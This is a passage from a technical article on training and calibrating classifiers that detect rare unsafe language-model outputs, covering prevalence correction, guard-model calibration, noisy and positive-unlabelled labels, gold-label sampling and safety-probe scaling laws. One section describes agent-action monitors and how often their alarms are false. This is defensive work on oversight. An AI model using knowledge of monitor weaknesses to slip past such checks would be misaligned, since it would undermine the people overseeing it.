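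| Type of text | Share of unsafe training examples | Share of real unsafe outputs | Share of safe outputs that look like it | Risk after correction | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon instructions | 50% | 5% | 0.05% | 50% | 9% |
| Encouragement of self-harm | 1% | 40% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 7% |

Even with the correct prevalence, one estimated risk is more than five times too high and the other is about 37 times too low. Changing π would not fix both, because the correction moves all the estimates in the same direction. The developer has to collect unsafe examples from live traffic, or at least estimate how common each type of harm is and correct each type separately.

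A miss rate measured on red-team examples can also distort the prevalence estimate. If a classifier misses 10% of those examples but 60% of real unsafe outputs, the Rogan and Gladen formula gives a prevalence of 0.04% instead of 0.1%. Safe examples can cause a similar problem. The Qwen Team paired dangerous prompts with harmless look-alikes, such as "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake". These pairs are good for training, but a false-flag rate measured on them does not apply to ordinary traffic.

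*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) adds that the assumption is hard to satisfy for rare classes in general. A handful of training examples cannot represent the variety of cases a classifier will later be applied to, even if they were selected without bias.

### Calibration of guard models

Correcting scores for a different prevalence also magnifies small errors in them. Suppose a classifier trained on equal classes gives a group of outputs a score of 0.99, but only 97% of such outputs in a balanced test set are unsafe, so the score is two percentage points too high. After correction to a prevalence of 0.1%, the estimated risk would be 9.0%, while the true risk would be 3.1%.

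Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, measured the calibration of 13 guard models, which are classifiers that screen prompts or outputs, including their own LLaDA-Guard. Their measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The table shows this error in percentage points for six of the models, first as an average over seven datasets and then for one dataset of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito". Ranking quality is the area under the precision-recall curve, with a maximum of 100.

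| Model | Ranking quality | Calibration error, average | Calibration error, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7 | 8.8 | 15.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7 | 10.9 | 23.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 84.1 | 12.7 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 13.8 | 23.5 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 81.4 | 25.8 | 65.4 |

Qwen3Guard ranked texts best but was among the less well-calibrated models. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average error of all 13 models, but its error on the harmless prompts was about twice that of the two Llama Guard models. Nearly all live traffic is safe, so the harmless prompts may be the more relevant test for a developer, although they are harder than ordinary ones.

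Some of the measured calibration error may come from wrong labels, which would make even perfect probabilities look miscalibrated. LLaDA-Guard's calibration error on BeaverTails was 14 points, but human auditors working with CourtGuard changed 15% of the labels in their sample from that dataset.

LLaDA-Guard is particularly easy to correct for prevalence. Most guard models predict the word "safe" or "unsafe" after reading a text. LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first on the assumption that the text is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe. Its score is

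s = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

which is an estimate of the log likelihood ratio. Lek and colleagues trained the model on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples and flag a text when s is above zero, which is right if half of all texts are unsafe. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a developer would add −6.9 to s before reading it as log odds. Lek and colleagues did not test this, and note that the real ratio of unsafe to safe texts is often unknown.

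*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025), which applies the odds rule to medical predictions, points out that a decision depends only on whether the risk is above or below the threshold. Scores therefore don't have to be accurate everywhere, but if the prevalence is uncertain, they have to be accurate across the range where the threshold might fall. Suppose a developer wants to flag every output with a risk above 1% and believes that the prevalence is between 0.05% and 0.2%. For a classifier trained on equal classes, the threshold then lies between 0.83 and 0.95, so gold labels are best used to check calibration in that range. An average over all scores, like the ones in the table, could hide a large error there.

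Developers can recalibrate a classifier with the formula that Epping and colleagues fitted to their raters' probabilities. Correcting for prevalence is the special case where α = 1 and β is the constant added to the log odds. If the classifier is overconfident, α must also be below 1, because correcting for prevalence alone will leave the extreme scores too extreme.

### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

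The Qwen Team changed the class ratio on purpose, to find borderline cases. Its classifiers sort texts into safe, unsafe and "controversial", a label for texts whose harmfulness depends on the context or the policy. The training data contained few examples of the third kind, so the developers generated the label as follows:

1. They split the training data into two halves.
2. On the first half, they trained models with extra safe examples and models with extra unsafe examples.
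3. These models labelled the second half. Texts on which the two kinds of model disagreed became "controversial".
4. The developers then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

The report is inconsistent about which ratio gave the stricter model. In a preliminary experiment, doubling the share of safe examples made the model more permissive, and some borderline texts changed from unsafe to safe. But in the description of the procedure, the "Strict" model, which tends to predict "unsafe", was trained with extra safe examples.

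Bayes' rule supports the preliminary experiment. Moving from equal classes to two safe examples for each unsafe one halves the odds that a text is unsafe, so a score of 0.60 becomes 0.43. The description of the procedure probably swaps the two names, but a developer who wants to copy the method should test this first.

The rule also predicts which texts become controversial. If one model is trained on twice as many safe examples as unsafe ones and the other on the reverse, and both are well calibrated, they will label a text differently when a balanced model would score it between 0.33 and 0.67. In theory, a single model with two thresholds would find the same texts, but separately trained networks also differ by chance, and some of the texts they label differently for that reason end up in the controversial category.

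A controversial text in this sense is one near the decision boundary. People may disagree about it, or it may be unfamiliar to the models. A group of texts that raters are split on may not count as controversial if they all happened to get the same training label.

The controversial label is still useful for adapting to different policies. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard counts controversial texts as unsafe, and in loose mode as safe. On prompts from ToxicChat, the largest model's F-score was 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another benchmark, strict mode scored higher, with 91.4 against 76.0. The Qwen Team's headline average uses the better mode for each benchmark, but a developer can find out which mode is better only by testing on data labelled under the intended policy.

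### When the labels give the wrong prevalence

So far the class frequencies in the training data have been true frequencies. With noisy labels, the developer sees only how often the labeller marks an output "unsafe". In the running example that is 1.089% of outputs, about 11 times the real prevalence. An adjustment based on this figure corrects for how often outputs are labelled unsafe rather than how often they are unsafe.

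Suppose a developer adds the log prior during training, using the observed rate of 1.089%. At prediction, the raw logit corresponds to a score of 0.999 for a plainly unsafe output and 0.48 for a plainly safe one, the same as with balanced class weights. Adding the log prior for the true prevalence of 0.1% then gives risks of 45% and 0.09%, which are both wrong. The correct order is to add back the observed prior first, which returns the noisy-label probabilities of 0.90 and 0.01, and then convert those using the error rates m and f.

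*Bounded Adjustment with Reliability-Guided Embedding for Imbalanced Learning with Noisy Labels* (Akhtar, Akarsh J. and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for any number of classes. It proves that its adjusted loss leads to the classifier with the lowest balanced error when the labels and the prior are correct. With noisy labels, the same proof applies to the observed labels and their frequencies, so the loss generally leads to a different classifier.

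Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues found an exception when there are two classes and the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. The same classifier then minimises balanced error on both noisy and gold labels. This result does not cover the predicted probabilities, or labelling errors that also depend on the content.

Akhtar and colleagues combine the adjustment with a bounded loss, so that a wrong label on a rare class can do only limited damage. If r is the prior-adjusted probability of the label that an output received, the loss for two classes is

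loss = 1/β + r^(1+β) + (1 − r)^(1+β) − [(1 + β)/β] · r^β

Their rule sets β to one half for two classes, which caps the loss at 3. When the adjusted probability of "unsafe" is 0.001, an "unsafe" label produces a gradient of 0.05, compared with 0.999 for cross-entropy. The loss is lowest on average when the probability matches the frequency of the labels, so unlike absolute error, which is also bounded, it doesn't push scores to zero or one. But both losses give little weight to correct labels on new kinds of harm.

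They tested the method on three sets of photographs in which some classes had many more images than others, after randomly replacing 20% or 40% of the training labels. Its balanced error averaged 70.0%, compared with 72.3% for logit adjustment with cross-entropy, and was the lowest of eight methods in all six tests. With clean labels, plain logit adjustment did best in seven of 12 comparisons and the new method in four.

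The bounded loss accounts for only part of the gain. The full method also has terms that pull together the network's internal representations of images with the same label and push different classes apart. On CIFAR-100 with 20% of labels replaced, cross-entropy had a balanced error of 76.4%. The bounded loss with the log prior lowered this only to 76.1%, and adding the term that pushes classes apart lowered it to 74.6%.

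The method did poorly on the rarest classes. On the dataset with 200 classes, with 40% of labels replaced, it recognised only 0.06% of images from the rarest third of classes, fewer than cross-entropy did. Replacing labels at random also made rare classes look more common than they were. In CIFAR-10, replacing 20% of the labels reduced the ratio between the most common and the rarest class from 101 to 13. The adjustment used these distorted frequencies, and Akhtar and colleagues leave open how to estimate the true frequencies within their method.

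## Learning when unreviewed outputs are not known to be safe

Suppose experts have confirmed 200 of the 1,000 unsafe outputs in the running example, and nobody has judged the other 999,800 outputs. This can happen when cases reach the experts through user reports, or when a review team records only the violations it finds. A developer who labels everything else "safe" mislabels 800 unsafe outputs. These are only 0.08% of the outputs labeled "safe" but 80% of the unsafe outputs. A classifier that fits these labels gives even a plainly unsafe output a score of about 0.2, so it flags nothing at a threshold of 0.5.

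Positive-unlabelled learning treats the labels of the 999,800 outputs as unknown. Its usual methods assume that every confirmation is correct, so the raw flags in the running example would not qualify as confirmed cases, because 92% of them are false.

### Dividing by the share confirmed

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, derived a simple correction. As before, η is the chance that an output with a given text is unsafe. Let c be the chance that experts have confirmed an unsafe output, whatever its text. Experts confirm only unsafe outputs, so

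probability of "confirmed" = c · η

The developer trains an ordinary classifier to predict "confirmed" and divides its score by c, which does not change the ranking of outputs. Here c is 200/1,000, or 0.2, so a score of 0.05 means a 25% chance that the output is unsafe. Dividing by c is the same as using the formula for noisy labels with a false-flag rate of zero and a miss rate of 80%.

The 25% applies to a new output. An unreviewed output in the training data with the same score has a slightly lower risk, because experts have already removed some of the unsafe outputs like it:

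risk if unreviewed = (1 − c)/c · score/(1 − score)

This gives 21%. Elkan and Noto also propose a method that enters each unreviewed output in the training data twice. This output would count as "unsafe" with a weight of 0.21 and as "safe" with a weight of 0.79.

They tested both methods on finding protein records that belonged in a specialised database. The F-score was 93.1% with the division and 94.2% with the weights, compared with 94.7% for a classifier that had all the true labels. However, 88% of the positive records were already confirmed, so the test was far easier than the running example.

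Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging the classifier's scores over confirmed unsafe examples that it did not train on. This average equals c only if every unsafe output can be identified with certainty from its text. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) call that assumption unrealistic in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*. If the true c is 0.2 but η averages 0.6 over unsafe outputs, because many resemble safe ones, the estimate of c is 0.12. Dividing a score of 0.05 by this estimate gives a risk of 42% instead of 25%.

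*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) explains that the data cannot determine c without an assumption of this kind, just as one judge's flags cannot determine its error rates. The 200 confirmed cases could be all the unsafe outputs (c = 1) or a tenth of 2,000 (c = 0.1). A separate estimate of prevalence, from gold labels or flag rates, determines c.

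### A loss without labelled safe outputs

A developer can also build the correction into training. With full labels, the average loss would be

π · (loss on unsafe outputs) + (1 − π) · (loss on safe outputs)

The confirmed cases provide the first average, but there are no labelled safe outputs to provide the second. The developer can obtain it by subtraction. Let U be the average loss over all traffic if every output had the label "safe". Let K₁ be the average loss on the confirmed cases with their correct label, and K₀ their average loss if they had the label "safe". Since U mixes safe and unsafe outputs,

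U = π · K₀ + (1 − π) · (loss on safe outputs)

Solving for the last term and substituting it gives

estimated loss = π · K₁ + (U − π · K₀)

Suppose a classifier scores unsafe outputs 0.9 and safe ones 0.01. With cross-entropy, K₁ is 0.105, K₀ is 2.303 and U is 0.01234. The bracket is then 0.01004, which is what the safe outputs would contribute if the developer could identify them. Kiryo and colleagues credit this approach to 2014 and 2015 papers by du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama.

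The bracket estimates a loss, which cannot be negative, but a flexible network can make the estimate negative by memorising the confirmed cases. Suppose it scores those 200 outputs 0.9999 and everything else almost zero, including the 800 unsafe outputs that nobody has confirmed. K₀ is then 9.21. The 200 memorised cases contribute 0.0018 to U, while the formula subtracts 0.0092, so the bracket is −0.0074. Pushing the 200 scores closer to 1 lowers the loss without limit but doesn't help the network detect the other 800.

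Kiryo and colleagues replace the bracket with zero whenever it is negative:

estimated loss = π · K₁ + max(0, U − π · K₀)

In practice, their program checks the bracketed term in every batch. If it is negative, the program takes a step that raises it, which undoes some of the memorisation. On four datasets with 1,000 confirmed positives each, networks overfitted when trained with the original loss but not with the non-negative version.

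Positives made up 40 to 50% of those datasets, and the batch check may trigger wrongly when positives are rare. Suppose a good classifier scores unsafe outputs 0.9 and safe ones 0.0001. A random batch of 128 outputs contains no unsafe output 88% of the time. In those batches U is 0.0001 and the formula subtracts 0.0023. The result is -0.0022, so the program lowers the scores of confirmed cases and raises those of safe outputs. The algorithm can tolerate slightly negative values, but Kiryo and colleagues left the tolerance at zero. In this example, a tolerance of 0.003 would ignore these chance negative values and still catch the network that memorised its cases.

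The loss also needs the prevalence π. Kiryo and colleagues tried values up to 20% too high or too low and found that underestimates did more harm than overestimates. For a rare class, an estimate from flag rates can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Finally, U has to cover all traffic, including the confirmed cases. If the developer removes the 200 cases from the pool, the prevalence of unsafe outputs in it drops from 0.1% to 0.08%, and the formula subtracts too much. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that published comparisons had often overlooked this, which put methods like Kiryo's at a disadvantage. Putting the confirmed cases back into the pool raised the non-negative method's accuracy from 82.0% to 85.5% on one version of CIFAR-10.

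### Confirmed cases from user reports and filters

Both corrections assume that the confirmed cases are a random sample of all unsafe outputs, an assumption called "selected completely at random". *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) still describes it as standard. User reports are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose half of the 1,000 unsafe outputs insult the user and the other half give weapon instructions to users who asked for them. Users report 190 of the insults but only 10 of the instructions.

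The overall c is still 0.2, but a plain insult now scores 0.38 and plain weapon instructions score 0.02. Dividing these scores by 0.2 gives risks of 190% and 10%. The ranking is also wrong, because a remark with a 10% chance of being an unsafe insult scores 0.038, higher than the weapon instructions, which are certainly unsafe.

If an existing filter misses unsafe outputs at random, the ones it catches are a random sample of all unsafe outputs. But if it never flags a certain kind of fraud, experts who read only flagged outputs will never confirm an example of it, and reweighting the confirmed cases can't make up for that. The developer also has to review some unflagged outputs.

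*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) introduced a weaker assumption, under which the chance that an unsafe output is confirmed may depend on its content. Bekker and colleagues weight the loss using this chance, e, called the propensity score. Each confirmed case counts as "unsafe" with weight 1/e and as "safe" with the negative weight 1 − 1/e, while unreviewed outputs count as "safe" with a weight of one. A reported insult then stands for 2.6 unsafe outputs and a reported set of weapon instructions for 50. The weighted loss is correct on average, but it depends heavily on the ten reported sets of weapon instructions. By Kish's formula, the 200 confirmed cases are equivalent to only about 38 equally weighted ones.

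A developer who randomly selects outputs for expert review, at a known rate for each type, knows the propensity scores. With user reports they are unknown, and a low score for "confirmed" could mean that the output is probably safe or that users seldom report its kind. Bekker and colleagues therefore assume that the propensity score e depends on only some of the features the classifier uses. If e depends only on topic, the developer can apply Elkan and Noto's correction within each topic, but must still estimate c separately for each one. They also describe an expectation-maximisation method that fits the classifier and the propensity scores together. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* argues that existing methods either have to estimate propensity scores or restrict the labelling process too much, and proposes a more general assumption.

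If reporting depends on something the data do not record, such as whether the user wanted the harmful answer, none of these methods can correct for it. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024) make this point in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, which gives reports of harmful content on social networks as an example of positive-unlabelled data. They also offer a test of the random-sample assumption:

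1. Train a classifier to predict "confirmed", and add its highest-scoring unreviewed outputs to the confirmed cases until the set has the expected number of unsafe outputs. In the running example, that means adding 800.
2. Repeatedly draw random subsets containing the same share of that set as experts confirmed, here 20%, and measure how much each differs from the whole.
3. Reject the assumption if the real confirmed cases differ from the whole more than nearly all of the random subsets do.

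The test detected various kinds of biased selection in their experiments, but it could miss the bias in the example above. Weapon instructions score so low that the 800 added outputs might be mostly insults and harmless rudeness. The reported insults would then look representative.

### False alarms from agent monitors

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applied these ideas to monitors that check records of AI agents' actions. In the four combinations of benchmark and monitor studied, 39 to 58% of alarms were false. The goal was to rank the alarms so that human reviewers would find the false ones first.

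Safe is therefore the positive class in this study. In each combination, the confirmed cases were 40 verified safe records that had not triggered an alarm. The unlabelled data were the records that did trigger one. This is an extreme case of biased selection, because a safe record that triggered an alarm could not be among the confirmed cases.

Their method shifts the internal representations of the 40 safe records towards those of the alarms, and penalises the model less for giving a high safety score to an alarm that looks likely to be false. It then combines the rankings of three such models into one and adjusts that ranking using similarities between records. The table compares the method with some of the alternatives on 510 alarms, 239 of them false. The area under the precision-recall curve is averaged over the four combinations, and the last column covers the top 5% of each ranking,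 27 alarms in all.

| Ranking | Area under precision-recall curve | False alarms among the top 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order (calculated) | about 49 | 12.6 |
| Monitor's own score | 53.4 | 12.0 |
| Non-negative loss | 53.4 | 12.7 |
| Bekker and Davis's propensity method | 54.1 | 12.0 |
| Small language model as judge | 57.8 | 18.0 |
| PULDA, the best of eight baselines | 59.2 | 17.0 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 64.4 | 22.7 |

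The non-negative loss did no better than chance at the top of the list, but the comparison may be unfair. Yan and colleagues supplied a class prior of 1.0 to 2.4%, whereas 39 to 58% of the alarms were actually safe. They also tried priors up to eight times larger, which made little difference to most methods, but even these were below 20%.

On a larger benchmark with 4,054 alarms, of which 638 were false, the new method ranked 94 false alarms in its top 5%, compared with 66 for PULDA. More than half of the alarms in the new method's top 5% were still genuine, so suppressing them automatically would be dangerous. Yan and colleagues intend the ranking only to set the order of human review.

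A developer looking for unsafe outputs that a filter missed has the reverse problem, since the confirmed cases are ones the filter caught. The study is only weak evidence that the method would work there, because almost half of the study's alarms belonged to the target class, compared with at most one in 1,000 outputs in the running example.

### Choosing a model without labelled safe outputs

Developers also have to choose an algorithm and its settings. Wang and colleagues point out that many papers on positive-unlabelled learning made these choices using labelled negatives, which the methods are supposed to do without. In their comparison of 17 algorithms on four datasets, no algorithm was best overall, and some early, simple methods did well. They recommend making these choices with two measures that need only confirmed and unlabelled examples.

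Proxy accuracy is

2π · (share of confirmed cases flagged) + (share of all outputs not flagged)

On average, this equals the true accuracy plus π, so it ranks classifiers correctly by accuracy. But when unsafe outputs are rare, a classifier that flags nothing can still score highest, as it can with ordinary accuracy.

Proxy AUROC treats all unlabelled outputs as safe and doesn't require the prevalence. It suits rare unsafe outputs much better than proxy accuracy does. Only 0.08% of the unreviewed outputs are unsafe, so proxy AUROC is almost identical to the true AUROC. But it doesn't show where to set the threshold. When Wang and colleagues used it to select a model for one algorithm, VPU, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 65.7%, compared with 84.9% when they used proxy accuracy.

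A developer who knows the prevalence can estimate precision too:

precision = π · recall / flag rate

Recall here is the share of held-out confirmed cases that the classifier flags. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows how to use the class prior to correct whole precision-recall curves, even when some of the confirmed cases are mislabeled.

These measures also require the confirmed cases to be a random sample. A classifier that catches every insult and no weapon instructions has a measured recall of 95% on the user reports described above, but it misses half of all unsafe outputs.

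## Using a small number of gold labels

User reports and filters reveal only some kinds of unsafe output, so a developer also needs to choose outputs for experts to give gold labels. Experts can label only a limited number. In the running example, 1,000 randomly chosen outputs would include one unsafe output on average, and none 37% of the time. Gold-labelling 1,000 flagged outputs instead would find about 83 unsafe ones, but none of the 100 that the labeller missed.

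### Sampling by score

A developer can divide the reviews between flagged and unflagged outputs and then undo the resulting bias with weights. If an output has a probability r of being chosen for review, it counts 1/r times, because it also stands for similar outputs that nobody read:

estimated number of unsafe outputs = Σ yᵢ / rᵢ

The sum runs over the reviewed outputs, and yᵢ is the gold label. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It is right on average if every output has some chance of review and the developer knows that chance. Suppose the experts read 500 outputs from each group:

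| Group | Outputs | Unsafe | Reviewed | Weight | Unsafe outputs found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,890 | 900 | 500 | 22 | 41 |
| Not flagged | 989,110 | 100 | 500 | 1,978 | 0.05 |

The estimate averages 1,000, the true number. But 95% of the time the experts find nothing unsafe in the unflagged group, and the estimate is then about 900. If they find one unsafe output there, it counts as 1,978 and raises the estimate to about 2,900. The standard error is about 460, compared with 1,000 if all the reviews go to random outputs.

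The best way to split reviews between flagged and unflagged outputs depends on the purpose. To minimise the standard error, the number of reviews in each group should be proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its labels, a rule Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. Here that means reviewing about 230 flagged outputs and 770 unflagged ones. A developer who mainly wants unsafe training examples should spend nearly all the reviews on flagged outputs.

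Reviewers can use a classifier's scores to split the unflagged outputs into smaller groups. Suppose 60 of the 100 missed outputs are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged ones. Then 400 reviews in that group would find 2.4 of them on average, each with a weight of 25. The other 40 would remain undetected among the 979,110 outputs with lower scores.

Training doesn't always need these weights. A classifier's score depends only on the text, so an output with a 10% risk still has a 10% risk after selection by score. A flexible classifier can learn that risk without weights, and correcting its scores for prevalence afterwards would make them too low. Selecting by a labeller's flag does change the risk, because the flag adds information that the text does not contain. Among outputs with a 10% risk, 91% of those the labeller flags are unsafe, so a developer who trains on reviewed flags needs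 the weights.

### Active learning at OpenAI

Active learning repeats this selection as the classifier improves. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* how OpenAI used active learning to build an early moderation classifier. Only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled included self-harm, and 0.017% included hateful threats.

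In each round, the latest classifier scored a large random batch of traffic. The developers then chose some texts at random, some that scored above a threshold, and some with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. They also adjusted the selection to make it more varied, but unlike inverse-probability weighting, this adjustment was not meant to make the sample representative, and it did not do so.

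The test of active learning started with 6,000 labelled public texts and ran for three rounds. Each round scored 500,000 texts from real traffic and chose about 2,000 for labelling. About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning had at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4% of random ones. The increase by category ranged from 10 times for sexual content involving minors to 22 times for hateful threats, whose share rose from 0.03% to 0.67%. If those shares cover all three rounds, random sampling found only about two hateful threats, so the figure of 22 is imprecise. Active learning also improved the classifier more than random sampling did in every category.

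High-score and uncertainty sampling can't find a new kind of fraud that the classifier scores low, and random sampling seldom does. With 50 such outputs in a million, 2,000 random reviews would find 0.1 on average. Markov and colleagues had a similar problem with some subcategories that stayed scarce after several rounds. They used a language model to write new examples based on the few they had, sent these for labelling, and saw a clear improvement.

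### Estimating the labeller's error rates

Gold labels can also supply the miss rate m and false-flag rate f for a corrected loss. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, proposed a method called gold loss correction. For safe and unsafe outputs, it works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the noisy labels.
2. Average its predicted probability of an "unsafe" label over the gold unsafe outputs. This estimates 1 − m. The same average over the gold safe outputs estimates f.
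3. Train a new classifier, using forward correction on the noisy labels and the ordinary loss on the gold ones.

An experiment on film reviews flipped between 0 and 100% of the labels in steps of ten percentage points and averaged the error over the eleven levels. With gold labels for 5% of the reviews, the method's average error was 25.2%. Training on the gold labels alone gave 36.9%. Training without correction gave 49.2%, as did forward correction with error rates estimated from anchor points.

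The benefit is smaller at ordinary error rates than in those averages. Once more than half the labels are flipped, an uncorrected classifier learns the opposite of the true labels, so its average error over all the noise levels has to be close to 50%. A method with a few gold labels can detect and undo the reversal.

The method also assumes that the noisy label gives no information about the true label beyond the text itself. If the text leaves real doubt about the true label, the estimated miss rate is too high, as it is with unclear anchor points. Running the labeller on the gold outputs and counting its mistakes is safer.

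Counting mistakes requires enough unsafe outputs. If there are k of them, the standard error of the miss rate is

√[ m(1 − m) / k ]

| Gold unsafe outputs | Standard error of a 10% miss rate | Random reviews needed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 points | 10,000 |
| 83 | 3.3 points | 83,000 |
| 225 | 2.0 points | 225,000 |

The 83 unsafe outputs found among the labeller's flags can't replace 83,000 random reviews, because the labeller flagged all 83 and would appear to miss nothing. We can use them to test a different labeller, but we will overestimate the share of unsafe outputs it catches if both labellers tend to miss the same ones.

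The formula gives a standard error of zero when the sample contains no misses, but a labeller that misses 26% of unsafe outputs would still catch every one in a sample of ten unsafe outputs 5% of the time.

The training correction depends much more on f than on m. When m is 10% and f is 1%, forward correction gives a soft label of 8.3% to a flagged output with a prior risk of 0.1%. The label would be 7.4% if the developer overestimated m as 20%, and 11.4% if the developer underestimated f as 0.7%. An error of that size in f is quite likely, because an estimate from 1,000 gold safe outputs has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. Random reviews that find nothing unsafe are still useful for training because they improve the estimate of f.

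### Correcting labels directly

Replacing wrong labels one at a time is slow. If experts review 1,000 random flags in the running example, they remove about 917 of the 9,990 false ones, which raises the share of correct flags in the training data only from 8.3% to 9.0%.

Markov and colleagues used a small audit to decide where a larger review was worthwhile. They split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the other half. Auditors then checked a random sample of the texts where the model and label disagreed. If more than 30% of those labels were wrong, annotators relabelled every disputed text. Relabelling takes much more work than the audit, since a good classifier would dispute about 10,000 labels in the running example.

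### Better labels or more labels

Another option is to train on many noisy labels and then tune the classifier on a few gold ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a budget between the two. They priced a weak label, produced by a small language model, at a tenth of a gold label. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, on the weak labels and then on the gold ones. The table shows the best split they found for each budget, averaged over three tasks that test common sense and reading.

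| Budget, in gold labels | Share of labels that are weak | Accuracy | Accuracy with gold labels on the most uncertain examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% | 79% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% | 87% |

(The second column is for gold labels on random examples.)

Weak labels were the better purchase when the budget was too small to buy enough gold labels to train on, but with a large budget only gold labels were worth buying. A budget of 257 paid for about 1,200 weak labels and 135 gold ones. At that budget, using the gold labels on the examples where the model was least certain raised accuracy by two points, about as much as accuracy varied between runs. It did not raise accuracy at the other budgets.

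Mallen and Belrose always selected the most uncertain examples to label, so the rest had no chance of being selected. A developer can tune a classifier on such labels but can't use them to estimate prevalence or recall, however they are weighted.

Putting two labelled examples in the model's prompt raised accuracy by up to five points. Weak labels worked about as well there as gold ones, so gold labels are better used for tuning.

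These results are hard to apply to rare unsafe outputs mainly because the examples came from balanced pools. In live traffic, a random sample of 135 outputs would contain an unsafe one only about 13% of the time. A developer would have to choose the tuning set by score, and the best split between weak and gold labels might then be different.

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, tested the effect of label quality on safety data while keeping the examples the same. From WildGuardMix, a dataset of prompts labelled safe or harmful, they selected prompts that a group of three classifiers scored between 0.35 and 0.65. Six university students relabelled 1,275 of these and wrote a sentence about what each user was trying to achieve, taking a median of 57 seconds per prompt.

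The students' labels were the opposite of the original ones in 27.5% of cases. A classifier trained on the original labels had a mean F-score of 0.800, compared with 0.811 for the students' labels and 0.822 for the students' labels with the descriptions of intent. The gain from 0.800 to 0.811 is small for such a large change in the labels. Ferrao and colleagues give no confidence interval for it, but an interval for another classifier in the same study extends about 0.012 either side, so chance could explain the gain.

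The new labels may not have been much better than the old ones. Students who labelled the same prompts agreed with a kappa of only 0.55, which is unsurprising because the prompts were selected for being borderline. Relabelling clearer mistakes might help more.

In another test, Markov and colleagues generated twice as many synthetic texts as their labelled training set contained. They took each label from the instructions or examples given to the generator instead of asking a person. Adding these texts made the classifier worse. They suspect the noise in the synthetic data did more harm because they already had a large set of good labels.

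### Scaling laws for safety probes

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, offer a way to predict how many labels a classifier needs. They trained probes, which read a language model's internal activations, on 32 to one million labels. They measured error as 1 − AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing. If N is the size of the monitored model in billions of parameters and D is the number of labels, their laws are

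E(N) = A · N^−α

E(N, D) = E(N) + [0.5 − E(N)] · B / (B + D√N)

E(N) is the lowest error a probe on a model of size N can reach. The error starts at 0.5 and falls towards E(N) as the number of labels, D, increases. It is halfway between 0.5 and E(N) when D is B/√N.

For one type of probe that separates true from false statements in the Qwen2.5 models, A is 0.15, α is 0.22 and B is 3,400. For the 7B model, the law predicts an AUROC of 0.68 with 1,000 labels and 0.86 with 10,000, with a limit of about 0.90. Predictions for this set of models were off by 0.03 on average and by 0.115 at most.

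When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, the half-way point was 8,200 labels for the 0.5B model and 240 for the 72B model, compared with about 4,900 and 400 from the shared formula. The half-way point also doesn't fall steadily with model size, since the 7B model needed more than twice as many labels as the 3B model. Mallen and Belrose had found a similar benefit of size, as 256 gold labels elicited most of a 70B model's knowledge but did not reliably do so for an 8B model.

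The number of labels needed also depends heavily on the task. With the 7B model, the probe needed 920 labels to reach an AUROC of 0.90 at recognising harmful requests, but 220,000 to reach it at judging whether a text broke a particular policy clause. The second task is closer to what an output classifier does.

The best type of probe also changes with the number of labels. On the true-or-false task with the 32B model, a simple probe that reads only the last token beat a more complex one with fewer than about 9,100 labels. A developer with a few hundred gold labels should probably start with the simple probe.

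These figures don't measure the effect of rarity or label noise. Wu and Wei built their datasets from pairs of texts that differ only in the part that decides the label, so 1,000 labels include 500 positive examples. In the running example, finding 500 unsafe outputs by random sampling would take about 500,000 reviews. Most of the labels were also clear by construction. The policy labels were probably noisier, because they came partly from human votes and LLM judges, but the researchers did not vary the noise to measure its effect on the half-way point.

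They refit the laws to the miss rate at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, which is more relevant to rare outputs than AUROC. The fit was about as good as before. But the test data were still balanced, and the tests left out the policy task.

### How much recall a gold sample can establish

A developer also has to keep some gold labels out of training to measure the finished classifier fairly. Precision is easy to measure. If the experts review 1,000 flagged outputs in the running example, they can estimate the labeller's 8.3% precision with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points.

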